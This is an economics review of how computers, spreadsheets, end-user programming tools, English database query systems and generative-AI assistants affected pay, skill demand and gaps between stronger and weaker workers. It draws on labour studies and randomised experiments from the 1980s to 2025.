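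In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), the economist Alan Krueger used US household surveys from 1984 and 1989 to test whether people earned more because they used a computer at work. After adjusting for education, experience and other characteristics, computer users earned 10 to 15% more than non-users. Because graduates were much more likely to use computers, Krueger estimated that the spread of computers could explain between a third and a half of the 1980s rise in the extra pay that came with education.

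John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited: Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?* They used German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. Computer users in Germany also earned more, by a margin similar to the American one. But people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work earned more too, as did people who worked sitting down.

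Almost every adult can use a pencil, so employers can't be paying extra for that skill. People who use pencils at work earn more because they have desk jobs, and people in desk jobs differ from others in ways that the surveys did not record. The same could be true of computers, since employers might have given the first machines to staff who were already good at their work.

DiNardo and Pischke's result means that comparing the pay of computer users and non-users can't separate the effect of the tool from the kind of person who gets it, however many background characteristics the researcher adjusts for, though it doesn't show that computers had no effect on pay. A survey that finds higher pay among users of AI assistants has the same weakness. Studies that track what happened after the tools changed are more useful.

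### Two floors of one bank

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane took that approach in *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a case study of a large American bank that had begun digitally imaging the cheques its customers deposited. The technology affected two back-office departments on different floors.

Downstairs, clerks with a high-school education typed in the amount written on each cheque and checked that deposits balanced. The new system scanned the cheques and read many of the amounts. Clerks typed in only the amounts it couldn't read, so the bank needed less of their labour.

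Upstairs, clerks dealt with exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts, suspected forgeries and cheques that customers had asked to stop. At first, each clerk handled one kind of exception, and paper cheques had to travel from desk to desk. If a stopped cheque also caused an overdraft, two clerks might work on the same account without knowing it. Once any clerk could call up an image of the cheque, managers gave each one all the exceptions for a group of accounts. For this broader job, the bank wanted people who could see how one problem led to another.

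The same technology therefore replaced skill on one floor and complemented it on the other. The outcome also depended on how managers divided the remaining tasks. They could have kept jobs upstairs narrow and used the images only to avoid carrying paper. The study covers one bank and has no comparison group, so it shows that both outcomes can occur but not how common each is.

Timothy Bresnahan had made a wider argument of this kind in *Computerisation and Wage Dispersion* (1999). He argued that the personal computers on professionals' desks had little effect on pay, and that the larger effect came from the systems that whole organisations used for records and transactions, such as those in banks and insurance companies. In his account, these systems took over routine clerical decisions and changed how firms organised office work. Demand then grew for people who could think of new uses for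 the systems and deal with customers and colleagues. If he is right, the popular story credits the spreadsheet with changes that came mostly from software that clerks and managers did not choose.

### Software in job advertisements

Later researchers could track individual employers' adoption of software through job advertisements, which name the programs applicants must know. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied office and administrative support jobs, which include secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and dispatchers. These jobs grew from under 12% of US employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, then fell back to their 1950s share by 2019.

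One study used about eight million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. It examined what else changed when an employer began to ask for software in a job title that had not mentioned any. Employers also asked for more education and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. The software was most often ordinary office software such as Word and Excel.

To measure effects on pay and employment, Dillender and Forsythe compared local labour markets. A direct comparison would mislead because booming areas may both buy software and raise pay. The researchers therefore predicted each area's adoption from its past mix of jobs and the national rate at which each kind of job took up software. An area with many jobs of the kinds that took up software nationally should have adopted more of it for reasons that had little to do with local conditions.

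An area one standard deviation higher in software use, a fairly typical gap between areas, had about one percentage point less employment in office support. Graduates in the remaining office-support jobs earned over 3% more. An earlier draft, Dillender and Forsythe's *White Collar Technological Change* (2019), reports that the share of office-support workers with a degree rose by 2.5 percentage points. Pay for office-support workers without a degree fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from no change. Outside office support, pay fell by about 1% for graduates and 4% for everyone else.

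The largest of those losses were in other jobs done mostly by women without degrees. Dillender and Forsythe think people who could no longer get office work competed for these jobs and pushed down pay. Total employment rose, but in the 2022 version of their paper most of the increase went to women with degrees.

These results have two weak points. First, firms were already asking for more education in the years before they added software to their advertisements, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The requirement jumped in the year they added it, which suggests that software mattered, but some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Second, a firm may use software for years before mentioning it in an advertisement. Excel was more than twenty years old by 2007, so an employer who first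 mentioned it in 2012 may have used it widely for a decade.

In *The Effect of Software Adoption on Skill Demand and Wage Inequality*, Contractor and Taska tried to separate the effect of new software from other changes happening at a firm around the same time. They used job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, covering many types of software and many occupations. If a firm's accountants get a new program in a year when the firm is expanding and hiring better people everywhere, skill requirements will rise among accountants, but also in the sales department, which got no new program. Contractor and Taska used such unaffected jobs to estimate the underlying trend in skill requirements within each firm and removed it.

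Each additional type of software made a job 1.1 percentage points more likely to require social skills and 0.8 points more likely to require analytic skills. Among employers who advertised, adopting software was associated with a 20% or 30% rise in vacancies in the adopting jobs (the draft gives both figures) and a 5% rise in the firm's other jobs.

The measures of analytic and social skill exclude software keywords, so the increase in demand for those skills does not consist of requirements to know a particular program. Employers who bought software wanted more of the skills it did not supply, and an easier interface would probably not remove that demand.

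Contractor and Taska then put these estimates into a model of the white-collar labour market and lowered the price of software by 20%, about as much as it fell during the decade. In the model, the pay advantage of high-wage scientific, technical and professional occupations rose by 20 points. Within occupations, the advantage of jobs that use software rose by 12 points, mostly because the higher requirements kept some workers out of them. These effects are large given that they come from changes of about one percentage point in job advertisements. They depend on the model's assumption that a person who falls short of a requirement can't do the job at all. Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise makes a similar assumption.

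Job advertisements don't show what happens to people who lose their jobs. Contractor and Taska cite a 2023 study by Braxton and Taska that followed such workers. Those who lost jobs in occupations with a lot of technological change earned less afterwards, perhaps because they no longer qualified for new jobs in their old occupation.

### Microsoft Office and the skill premium

Atalay and colleagues found a more favourable result for less educated workers, at least for office software. They searched 4.2 million job advertisements, printed in the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1960 and 2000, for mentions of 48 technologies, from the programming language FORTRAN to Excel. They also counted words that describe tasks, such as "analyze", "negotiate" and "bookkeeping".

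Within the same occupation, job advertisements that mentioned a technology usually contained more words about analysis and fewer about routine work. But for most office programs, the advertisements contained fewer words about analysis, and those that mentioned Excel or PowerPoint contained more words about dealing with people, such as "presenting" and "selling".

Atalay and colleagues put these patterns into a model in which workers choose an occupation and a technology based on what they are good at. They then made each technology too expensive for anyone to use and calculated how much less people would have earned in 2000. The results for Unix, an operating system that programmers and engineers used, are an example of how a specialist's tool affects earnings.

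| Technology removed | Effect on the least educated | Effect on the most educated | Effect on inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | −2.3% | −1.8% | Slightly higher |
| Unix | −0.3% | −1.2% | Lower |

The least educated here are people who did not finish high school, and the most educated are people with a postgraduate degree. In the model, Microsoft Office slightly lowered the skill premium and helped women a little more than men, while Unix raised the skill premium. Without the 48 technologies, average earnings would have been 15% lower, and the gap between college and high-school graduates would have been about four points smaller, which is 17% of the growth in this gap between 1960 and 2000. Burstein, Morales and Vogel, whom Atalay and colleagues cite, attributed 60% of the growth between 1984 and 2003 to computers. Burstein and colleagues considered all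 computer use, while Atalay and colleagues looked only at programs and machines named in advertisements, and missed some of those.

Office software narrows pay gaps in this model partly because so many occupations use it, whereas a tool that only engineers can use mostly helps engineers. It also narrows them because it is associated with tasks that involve dealing with people, while graduates' advantage over others is largest in analysis.

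The levelling is small and applies only to relative incomes. If Office was worth 2.3% of income to someone who earned $20,000 in 2000 and 1.8% to someone who earned $60,000, it was worth about $460 and $1,080 a year, so the dollar gap between them widened. The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on which words appear next to "Excel" in job advertisements, and only 0.04% of them mentioned Excel. Nobody has observed an economy without Office to compare it with.

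The best causal evidence comes from Norway and concerns broadband, not spreadsheets or office software. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), by Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, uses a government programme that brought broadband to municipalities at different times because funding was limited. Firms did not choose when their area got access, so their own plans to hire better workers can't explain the results. Where broadband arrived, pay and employment improved for graduates and worsened for workers without degrees. Akerman and colleagues found that broadband helped graduates with abstract, non-routine tasks and replaced less educated workers in routine ones.

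Broadband is much less like a spreadsheet than Office is, because firms use it for many purposes. Although whole towns received it at once, it still favoured people with more education, which casts doubt on the idea that wide access is enough to narrow the gap between more and less skilled workers.

### Where the gains went

The studies of Office and of office-support jobs can both be right, even though their findings seem to conflict. Dillender and Forsythe compare areas with each other. If software made accounts and letters cheaper across the whole country, the benefit to workers everywhere would not show up in their comparison. The model that Atalay and colleagues built includes such nationwide effects, but it leaves out the difficulty an individual clerk may have finding a new job in their town. High-school graduates could therefore have gained a little from Office on average, even if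 those who wanted to be secretaries lost a good deal.

Spreadsheets replaced hand calculation, which employers had paid clerks to do. They also raised the value of knowing what to calculate, which people trained in accounting or finance were more likely to know. Employers still asked for a degree in the occupations that grew, so automating the arithmetic was not enough to open that work to clerks without one. They increasingly asked for a degree in advertisements for the remaining clerical jobs too. The studies with stronger causal evidence mostly point to gains for graduates. The case for gains among the least skilled rests on one model with a small effect, in which the highly paid still gained more in dollars.

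All of these records miss people who began to do their own calculations while keeping the same job title. Pallatto (2013), in *30 Years Ago*, lists stock traders and marketing managers as well as accountants among the early users of spreadsheets. Goldstein describes doctors who calculated anaesthesia doses and a casino that worked out where to place its slot machines. Many of these were new-task gains for people with domain knowledge and little or no training in computing. Having a spreadsheet did not guarantee full use of it, however. Bricklin's mother, a middle-school principal, kept track of her students in her son's program for a couple of years before she found out that it could calculate.

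## Earlier attempts to let non-programmers direct computers

The spreadsheet was one of several tools meant to let people without programming skills direct a computer. Others came closer to ordinary language, and a few accepted typed English sentences decades before large language models. Researchers studied some of these tools and found out what still gave people trouble once the commands became easier.

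### COBOL

In 1959 a group of computer makers and US government agencies began designing COBOL, a programming language for business. They wanted it to use as much plain English as possible so that more people could state problems to a computer. A COBOL program can contain the line "ADD OVERTIME TO BASIC-PAY GIVING GROSS-PAY", which a payroll manager can read without training.

Writing a whole program was harder. The programmer had to declare the exact length of every field, open the files, read the records one at a time and specify what should happen when they ran out. The English could also mislead, because a full stop ended a condition, and a misplaced one could change which employees a rule applied to without causing an error message.

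Professional programmers became COBOL's main users. They could learn it faster than machine code and move programs between different makers' computers. Most managers did not use it, and Turner, Jarke and colleagues (1982), in *Using Restricted Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, found it hard to imagine many middle-level executives learning such languages. They reported that hardware had become more than 100 times cheaper for the same performance in ten years, while the cost of developing an application had hardly changed. By one estimate, companies had a backlog that would take three to four years to clear even if nobody asked for anything new. Cheaper hardware had made many more programs worth writing, but COBOL had not lowered the cost of programming enough to meet the demand.

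### Doing without programmers

James Martin, a British consultant and writer on computing, argued in the early 1980s that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that most computers would have to do at least part of their work without a programmer. His book *Application Development Without Programmers* proposed giving office staff fourth-generation languages, in which people describe the report they want and the software works out the steps. (The first three generations were machine code, assembly language and languages like COBOL.) In FOCUS, a widely sold fourth-generation language, three short lines can add up sales by region and print the totals under headings. The same report in COBOL could take pages.

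John Rockart and Lauren Flannery interviewed 200 people at seven companies who used tools meant to let non-programmers direct computers, and published the results in 1983. The largest group were people in departments such as finance or marketing who had become skilled with the tools and wrote reports for their colleagues. They didn't think of themselves as programmers, but their colleagues brought them requests, much as they had once gone to the data-processing staff. The tools had reduced the skill needed to operate a computer, and those who gained most had domain knowledge and were willing to learn the software.

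The number of computer programmers grew from about 440,000 in 1983 to about 610,000 in 1998, somewhat faster than total employment, according to the household survey behind the Census Bureau's figures on clerks and accountants. The number of systems analysts and computer scientists, whose jobs include working out what a system should do, grew from under 300,000 to almost 1.5 million. Changing job titles probably explain some of the difference in growth between the two groups, and personal computers and networks created much of the new work. The figures can't show how many programmers firms would have hired without fourth-generation languages, but firms clearly still needed programmers.

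Low-code tools, a name that caught on in the 2010s, replace most typed commands with screens that the user assembles. In Microsoft's Power Apps, for example, people drag buttons and lists into place, link them to a spreadsheet or database and write short formulas for the rest. The wholesaler's office manager could use Power Apps to build a phone app that shows salespeople their unpaid invoices. She would still have to decide whether one customer can have several branches, who may see whose accounts, and what happens when two people change the same record. Professional developers also use low-code tools to save time on routine screens. The number of software developers in the United States kept growing as these tools spread, but many other things increased demand for software, so the growth is weak evidence about the effect of low-code.

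### English against SQL

The closest precedent for today's natural-language interfaces is a group of systems that let people query databases in English. The trade publication EDP Analyzer (1982) described one commercial product, Intellect, that turned free-form English sentences into database queries. Intellect competed mainly with formal query languages such as SQL, which their designers had also hoped business people would use.

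The most realistic comparison took place at New York University's business school. In *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983) compared IBM's English system with SQL, using a database of about 25,000 alumni and donors and their gifts. The researchers had expected deans and fundraisers to use the system themselves, but these people had neither the time nor the patience. Instead, eight paid students and graduates, aged 22 to 30 and with little computing experience, handled their requests. Four began with English and four with SQL, and they switched after about six weeks.

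One simple request was for California alumni whose surnames began with S. In SQL, users had to know that the table was called "donors" and that the code for alumni was "al". Users asking in English did not need to know either, but they had to end the question with "whose last name is like S%", where the percent sign is SQL's symbol for "anything may follow". Harder requests could take up to about 20 queries.

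| Result | SQL | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved essentially correctly | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| The same, after the switch only | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Minutes per task | 108 | 120 |
| Queries submitted per task | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Words and symbols per query | 34 | 11 |

English queries were much shorter, but people needed more of them and solved fewer tasks. All eight participants said they preferred SQL. When five of them returned later and could choose either language, they used SQL for 26 of 30 tasks, including most of those the researchers had designed to suit English. They complained that a small rewording could make a working English question fail, and that the system did not show them what had gone wrong. After a failed query, SQL users tended to correct it and try again, while English users tended to reword the whole question.

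Some of the gap came from the prototype. The English system had several bugs that IBM's software team fixed only near the end of the first six weeks, so the results after the switch are a fairer comparison. Everyone also worked over noisy telephone lines on terminals that printed on paper. The researchers also graded individual queries by the method of earlier laboratory experiments. Only 22% of English queries were essentially correct, against 46% of SQL queries. When they also counted queries that a good system should have been able to correct, English scored 75.5% and SQL 57%. Much of what people typed in English was therefore clear enough for a good system to interpret, and better software could have reversed the ranking.

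The English system also produced larger differences between people. Only three of the eight participants solved any task with it, and one person had more than half of the successes. Jarke and colleagues concluded that people either understood how to use it or did not. This looks like the opposite of levelling, but the percentages imply only about seven successful English tasks, so one capable person could have produced the pattern.

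Laboratory experiments found smaller differences between English and formal query languages. *Choosing a Database Query Language* (Jarke and Vassiliou, 1982, revised 1984) lists several. In one, Small and Weldon (1983) asked 20 people to solve one set of retrieval problems in English and another in a subset of SQL, using a simulated system. People were equally accurate in both. They were faster with SQL, but only if they had done the English session first, and mainly on problems where the hard part was organising the search. SQL seems to have helped because its structure matched that part of the problem. In another experiment, Shneiderman found that people asked about as many valid questions in either language, but English users asked more questions that the database could not answer.

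English did better in some later comparisons. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, used SQL, a graphical interface and an English system. None of the three was best overall, but English was better for questions that combined many tables and for questions unlike those in the training. *A Comparison of Linear Keyword and Restricted Natural Language Data Base Interfaces*, a 1992 laboratory experiment, found that novices did significantly better in restricted English than in a formal keyword language.

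Practice also mattered. Turner and colleagues describe a study of the same IBM software in which one person submitted 2,214 queries over a long period, and only 6.6% contained errors. The person stuck to phrasings that had worked before. Users still had to learn restricted English to operate the computer, though this was a smaller skill than the one it replaced.

Researchers at the time disagreed about who would benefit. Shneiderman expected English to suit people who knew their subject well but the software badly. Malhotra and Wladawsky expected it to help people who knew little about either, because it demanded the least specialised knowledge. Turner and colleagues thought users would need some knowledge of both, since they had to know what the system could understand and what was worth asking. The New York experiment could not settle this because the researchers deliberately chose eight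 similar people. Jarke and Vassiliou report that programmers did better overall in experiments that compared them with non-programmers, though most of these experiments tested formal languages.

In 1985 the research firm Ovum forecast that querying in English would be a standard option in database software by 1987. Ten years later, Androutsopoulos and colleagues reported that systems with this option were still exotic, partly because forms and graphical interfaces had become good alternatives.

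### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who helped establish programming as a rigorous discipline, thought programming in natural language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short essay from the late 1970s, he doubted that moving work to the machine would make life simpler for people. He argued that an interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across it is work too, and a worse interface can mean more work for both the person and the machine.

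Dijkstra's main argument was that people can easily say things that make no sense in ordinary language without noticing, whereas following the few simple rules of a formal notation excludes many meaningless statements. He welcomed programming languages that turned silly mistakes into error messages, because those mistakes would otherwise have produced wrong answers that looked right. He also thought notation helped people think, and pointed out that algebraic symbols let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius.

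Androutsopoulos and colleagues give examples of imprecise requests in English. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", the employees have the licence, but if "driving" is changed to "export", the company probably has it. A request for applicants who live in California and Arizona means applicants in either state, although "and" normally means both. One early system was asked for the titles of employees in Los Angeles and reported the state where each employee worked, because it read "in" as the postal code for Indiana.

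The reply to Dijkstra is that a request doesn't have to be precise at first. Like a human programmer, software can ask questions, make reasonable guesses and revise the result when the user objects. In the 1970s, a system called Rendezvous already helped users formulate their questions through dialogue. If a user asks for "employees in the division making shoes", a system can ask whether the division or the employees make the shoes, or print both answers with labels.

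This is a good reply to the problem of ambiguity, and language models have made it much stronger because they can use context to resolve most cases like the driving licence without asking. The model also still turns the request into a precise program, in SQL or another formal language, before anything runs. But asking works only if the software can detect that something is unclear or missing, which it can't do with an arrangement like the one the office manager made by phone, and revising works only if somebody notices that the result is wrong. Dijkstra underestimated what machines would understand, but his concern about undetected mistakes still applies.

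### How many people program without being programmers

Estimates of how many people program at work depend heavily on what counts as programming. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that 55 million people in the United States would do end-user programming by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, traced that number to its source and found that it was a forecast of how many people would use computers in businesses, whether or not they programmed. The forecast also assumed that rates of computer use would stay constant.

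They used newer data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to make a forecast for American workplaces in 2012:

| Group | Forecast for 2012 |
| --- | --- |
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
| People who would describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million |

The third and fourth rows imply that more than ten million people say they program but don't do it for a living. This is the table's best single estimate of end-user programmers, although it probably leaves out many people who write formulas without thinking of it as programming. The 55 million is an upper limit, because many people only type data into spreadsheets or read them. Felienne Hermans and Emerson Murphy-Hill examined about 15,800 spreadsheets from the e-mail archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy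 company, and found that only around 9,100 contained a formula.

These are forecasts rather than counts, and later research on end-user programming has kept citing them. Even so, they show that a tool for people who program a little could affect many more workers than a tool for professional programmers.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are the best evidence of what happens when millions of people build software without training in how to test it. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected the studies in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, revised 2008). Since 1995, auditors had found errors in 88% of the 113 real spreadsheets they examined.

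That percentage includes any spreadsheet with at least one error, so it rises with spreadsheet size. Panko prefers the cell error rate, the share of cells in which somebody made a mistake. A cell that is wrong only because it refers to another wrong cell doesn't count. He concluded that even carefully developed spreadsheets have errors in 1% or more of their formula cells. If mistakes occur independently at a 1% rate, a sheet with 200 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

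The studies counted errors differently. Some auditors recorded every error, while the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet only if an important result was off by at least 5%, and 91% of its 23 spreadsheets still met that test. Clients are also more likely to pay for audits of large and important models than of short lists, so the 88% doesn't apply to all spreadsheets. Many of the errors behind that figure may have done little harm. An error in one formula can be harmless or cost millions, depending on which other formulas use its result.

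Experiments avoid this selection problem because everybody builds the same model. In a study published in 1987, IBM researchers Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. Although the participants were experienced and quite confident that their work was accurate, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors. They planned little beforehand and spent little time checking systematically afterwards.

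Panko points out that professional programmers make mistakes about as often as spreadsheet users when they first write code. But software companies spend a large part of each project on testing and on reading each other's code, while most spreadsheet users do neither. Reading also catches fewer errors than people assume. In one of Panko's experiments, students who inspected a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the errors he had planted, and groups of three found 83%. An easier way of writing formulas would remove some typing and reference errors, but it would not give users someone else to check their work.

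### Where the comparison with today's AI fails

COBOL, fourth-generation languages, English query systems and spreadsheets all made it easier to operate a computer, but people still had to decide exactly what they wanted and check whether they had got it. AI systems differ from these older tools in ways that affect both tasks, so the history of those tools is only a partial guide to who gains from AI.

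The older English systems could process only a small part of the language. In the New York experiment, about 18% of English queries failed because the designers had set the system up incompletely for the alumni database, for example by leaving a word out of its dictionary. Users spent much of their effort finding a sentence that the software would accept. Current models accept almost any phrasing, so the low success rates of the 1980s are weak evidence of how well novices do now. Researchers have since tested directly whether phrasing still matters in subtler ways.

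The older systems also tended to fail visibly. People in the New York experiment often ended a session knowing they had no answer. An agent that misunderstands a request is more likely to return finished work, as when participants in Ma and colleagues' study submitted models with a fatal flaw. Novices now get much further than they did in 1983, but they have more output to check and fewer signs that something is wrong.

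But AI can help people specify what they want and check the result, which a fourth-generation language could not do. It can suggest a definition of "unpaid", point out that two customers share a name, write tests, or have a second model read the formulas. Panko's result for groups suggests that extra readers catch errors that one person misses, but his readers were people, and two copies of one model may miss the same errors. If this help is good enough, it weakens the strongest reason for expecting experts to keep their lead.

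The history of these tools is least useful for predicting demand for programmers. Each of the older tools could do only a limited range of tasks, and companies hired professionals for the rest. Programmers kept their jobs after FOCUS and Power Apps partly because those tools could not do most of a programmer's work. AI agents have no such built-in limit, because they write the same languages as professionals and work on the same programs.

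## Experiments with AI assistants in people's own jobs

Experiments can measure directly who gains from AI. Researchers give an AI tool to some people, withhold it from others who do the same work, and compare the results. If researchers assign the tool at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, which avoids the problem that DiNardo and Pischke found in comparisons of computer users with non-users.

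In most of the early experiments, people used an AI assistant for a kind of work they already knew, and the weaker workers gained most. These results, from tools of 2020 to 2023, are the main evidence that AI assistants narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Trials of people doing technical work that is new to them may show a different pattern.

### Support staff and their best colleagues

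In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small US businesses by text chat. The company gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies, which the worker could send, change or ignore, and linked to the company's technical documents.

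The company randomly assigned the tool only in a pilot with about 50 people. In the main rollout, managers decided who started when, and members of the same team started in different months because there were too few trainers and licences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the tool with the change among coworkers who did not yet have it. This method would overstate the tool's effect if managers had chosen people who were about to improve anyway. But the 22 pilot workers randomly chosen to get the tool improved by a similar amount, which makes that less likely.

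On average, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from a base of about two. The researchers had ranked workers beforehand by speed, share of problems solved and customer ratings. The lowest fifth gained 36%, or about half a problem an hour, while the top fifth gained nothing, so the gap shrank in both relative and absolute terms. The top fifth's share of problems solved and customer ratings fell slightly.

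The way the developers trained the assistant probably explains much of this. They used past chats labelled by outcome, and marked the ones written by top performers. The model could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Its suggestions showed weaker workers roughly what a strong colleague would have written, but gave strong workers little that was new. With the assistant, weaker workers also changed their writing more than stronger workers did, and their chats became more like the stronger workers' chats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two groups' chats was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics customers raise also affect the wording.

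Occasional software failures left workers without the assistant's suggestions, which showed whether they had learned from it. After one month with the assistant, workers handled chats during a failure not much faster than they had before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster, mostly if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Workers therefore seem to have learned some of the skill that the assistant supplied. But failures were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the worker solved the problem.

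The skills involved were product knowledge and tact with customers. Both are closer to domain knowledge than to skill at operating software, so this levelling differs from the kind that occurs when software writes an office manager's formulas. It also depended on having strong colleagues to copy. Top workers came to follow the suggestions as often as everyone else, although the quality of their own work slipped, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions will have fewer good original answers to learn from.

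### Writers, developers and consultants

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for the second task. This group finished 11 minutes sooner than the control group, which took 27 minutes. Experienced professionals who did not know who had used AI graded the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

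In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. In the ChatGPT group the correlation was only 0.14. Among ChatGPT users, people with low and high first grades both saved about ten minutes. Those with low first grades also gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high first grades got no better grades.

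Most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, so their grades stopped reflecting differences between writers. On average, their grades were no higher than those of unedited ChatGPT output. This is close to the theoretical case in which an AI does the whole task and people use its version whenever it is better than their own.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses randomised trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials began between September 2022 and October 2023, when Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. At the manufacturer, everyone got Copilot within weeks, in a random order.

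Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are pieces of finished work submitted for review. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's data included developers' experience and job level. The table gives the gain in pull requests at Microsoft for a lower and an upper group of developers, split in three ways.

| Split by | Lower group | Upper group | Chance of so large a difference if the true gains were equal |
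| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 21% |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Output before the trial | 33% | 24% | 65% |

Each split suggests levelling, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Even if the last row is right, the gap in the number of completed pull requests probably widened. The lower group's percentage gain was only about 1.4 times the upper group's, and developers with above-average output had almost certainly been completing more than 1.4 times as many pull requests as the others.

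In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After each consultant did a first task without AI, the team randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants then developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had chosen work that GPT-4 could do well. Their work scored an average of 4.4 out of 10 for quality without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved most. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, an essay about such studies, puts the improvements at about 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper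 half.

This comparison probably overstates the levelling. It covers only consultants who had AI, and compares their scores on the shoe task with their scores on the first task. Consultants who did badly the first time through bad luck or a harsh grader would tend to improve without any help, and those who had been lucky would tend to do worse. First scores were a poor guide to later ones. Among consultants with the same access to AI, a score one point higher on the first task went with a score only about 0.17 points higher on the second. A fairer test would compare each half with equally ranked consultants who had no AI. Noy and Zhang had such a control group.

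The remaining consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

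Newer models may well solve this case. But people accepted fluent answers that contained a serious flaw, as they did in Ma and colleagues' attrition exercise. Skill still helped, since consultants who had solved the first case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve this one.

### People with and without degrees

All four studies compare people within one occupation or among college-educated professionals. Boston Consulting Group hires about 1% of its applicants, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that even their "lower skill" consultants would look highly skilled almost anywhere else. A narrower gap within such a group does not show that AI narrows the gap between a consultant and a warehouse worker, or between people with and without degrees. Two experiments compared people with different levels of education, and their results conflict.

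Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, recruited 1,041 British adults in July 2023 and encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT. Participants improved a rude, badly spelled email, judged how persuasive two texts about a universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The ChatGPT group scored higher on a five-point scale, by 0.8 points on the email, 0.4 on the persuasive texts and 1.4 on the passage. People with and without degrees gained about the same, as did people in professional and other occupations, so the gaps between them persisted. Younger people gained more. Without ChatGPT, those aged 35 or under did little or no better than those over 50, but with it they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher.

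Haslberger and colleagues also measured the spread of grades across all participants as the standard deviation divided by the average. With ChatGPT, this relative spread fell slightly on the email and the passage, and rose on the persuasive texts. But the average grade rose so much that the standard deviation itself must have grown on all three tasks. On the email, the average rose by 0.8 on a scale that ends at 5, an increase of at least 19%. The relative spread fell by only about 5.5%, so the standard deviation rose by at least 12%. Some of this increase may come from people who were encouraged to use ChatGPT but didn't.

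Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found a large levelling effect in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a workplace such as a cafeteria. They had to find the cause in a short report with text, a chart and a table, then write back with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

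Without the assistant, people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap by three quarters, to 0.14. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it.

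The gap could have narrowed just because the more educated reached the top of the scale. Cruces and colleagues checked this and found that most people's scores were well below it. About 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated ended up at or near the top, so the limit may explain some of the narrowing but probably not most of it.

They then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than less educated people who had not, but still scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it. The assistant had narrowed the gap between the two education groups much more in the work itself than in their understanding of it.

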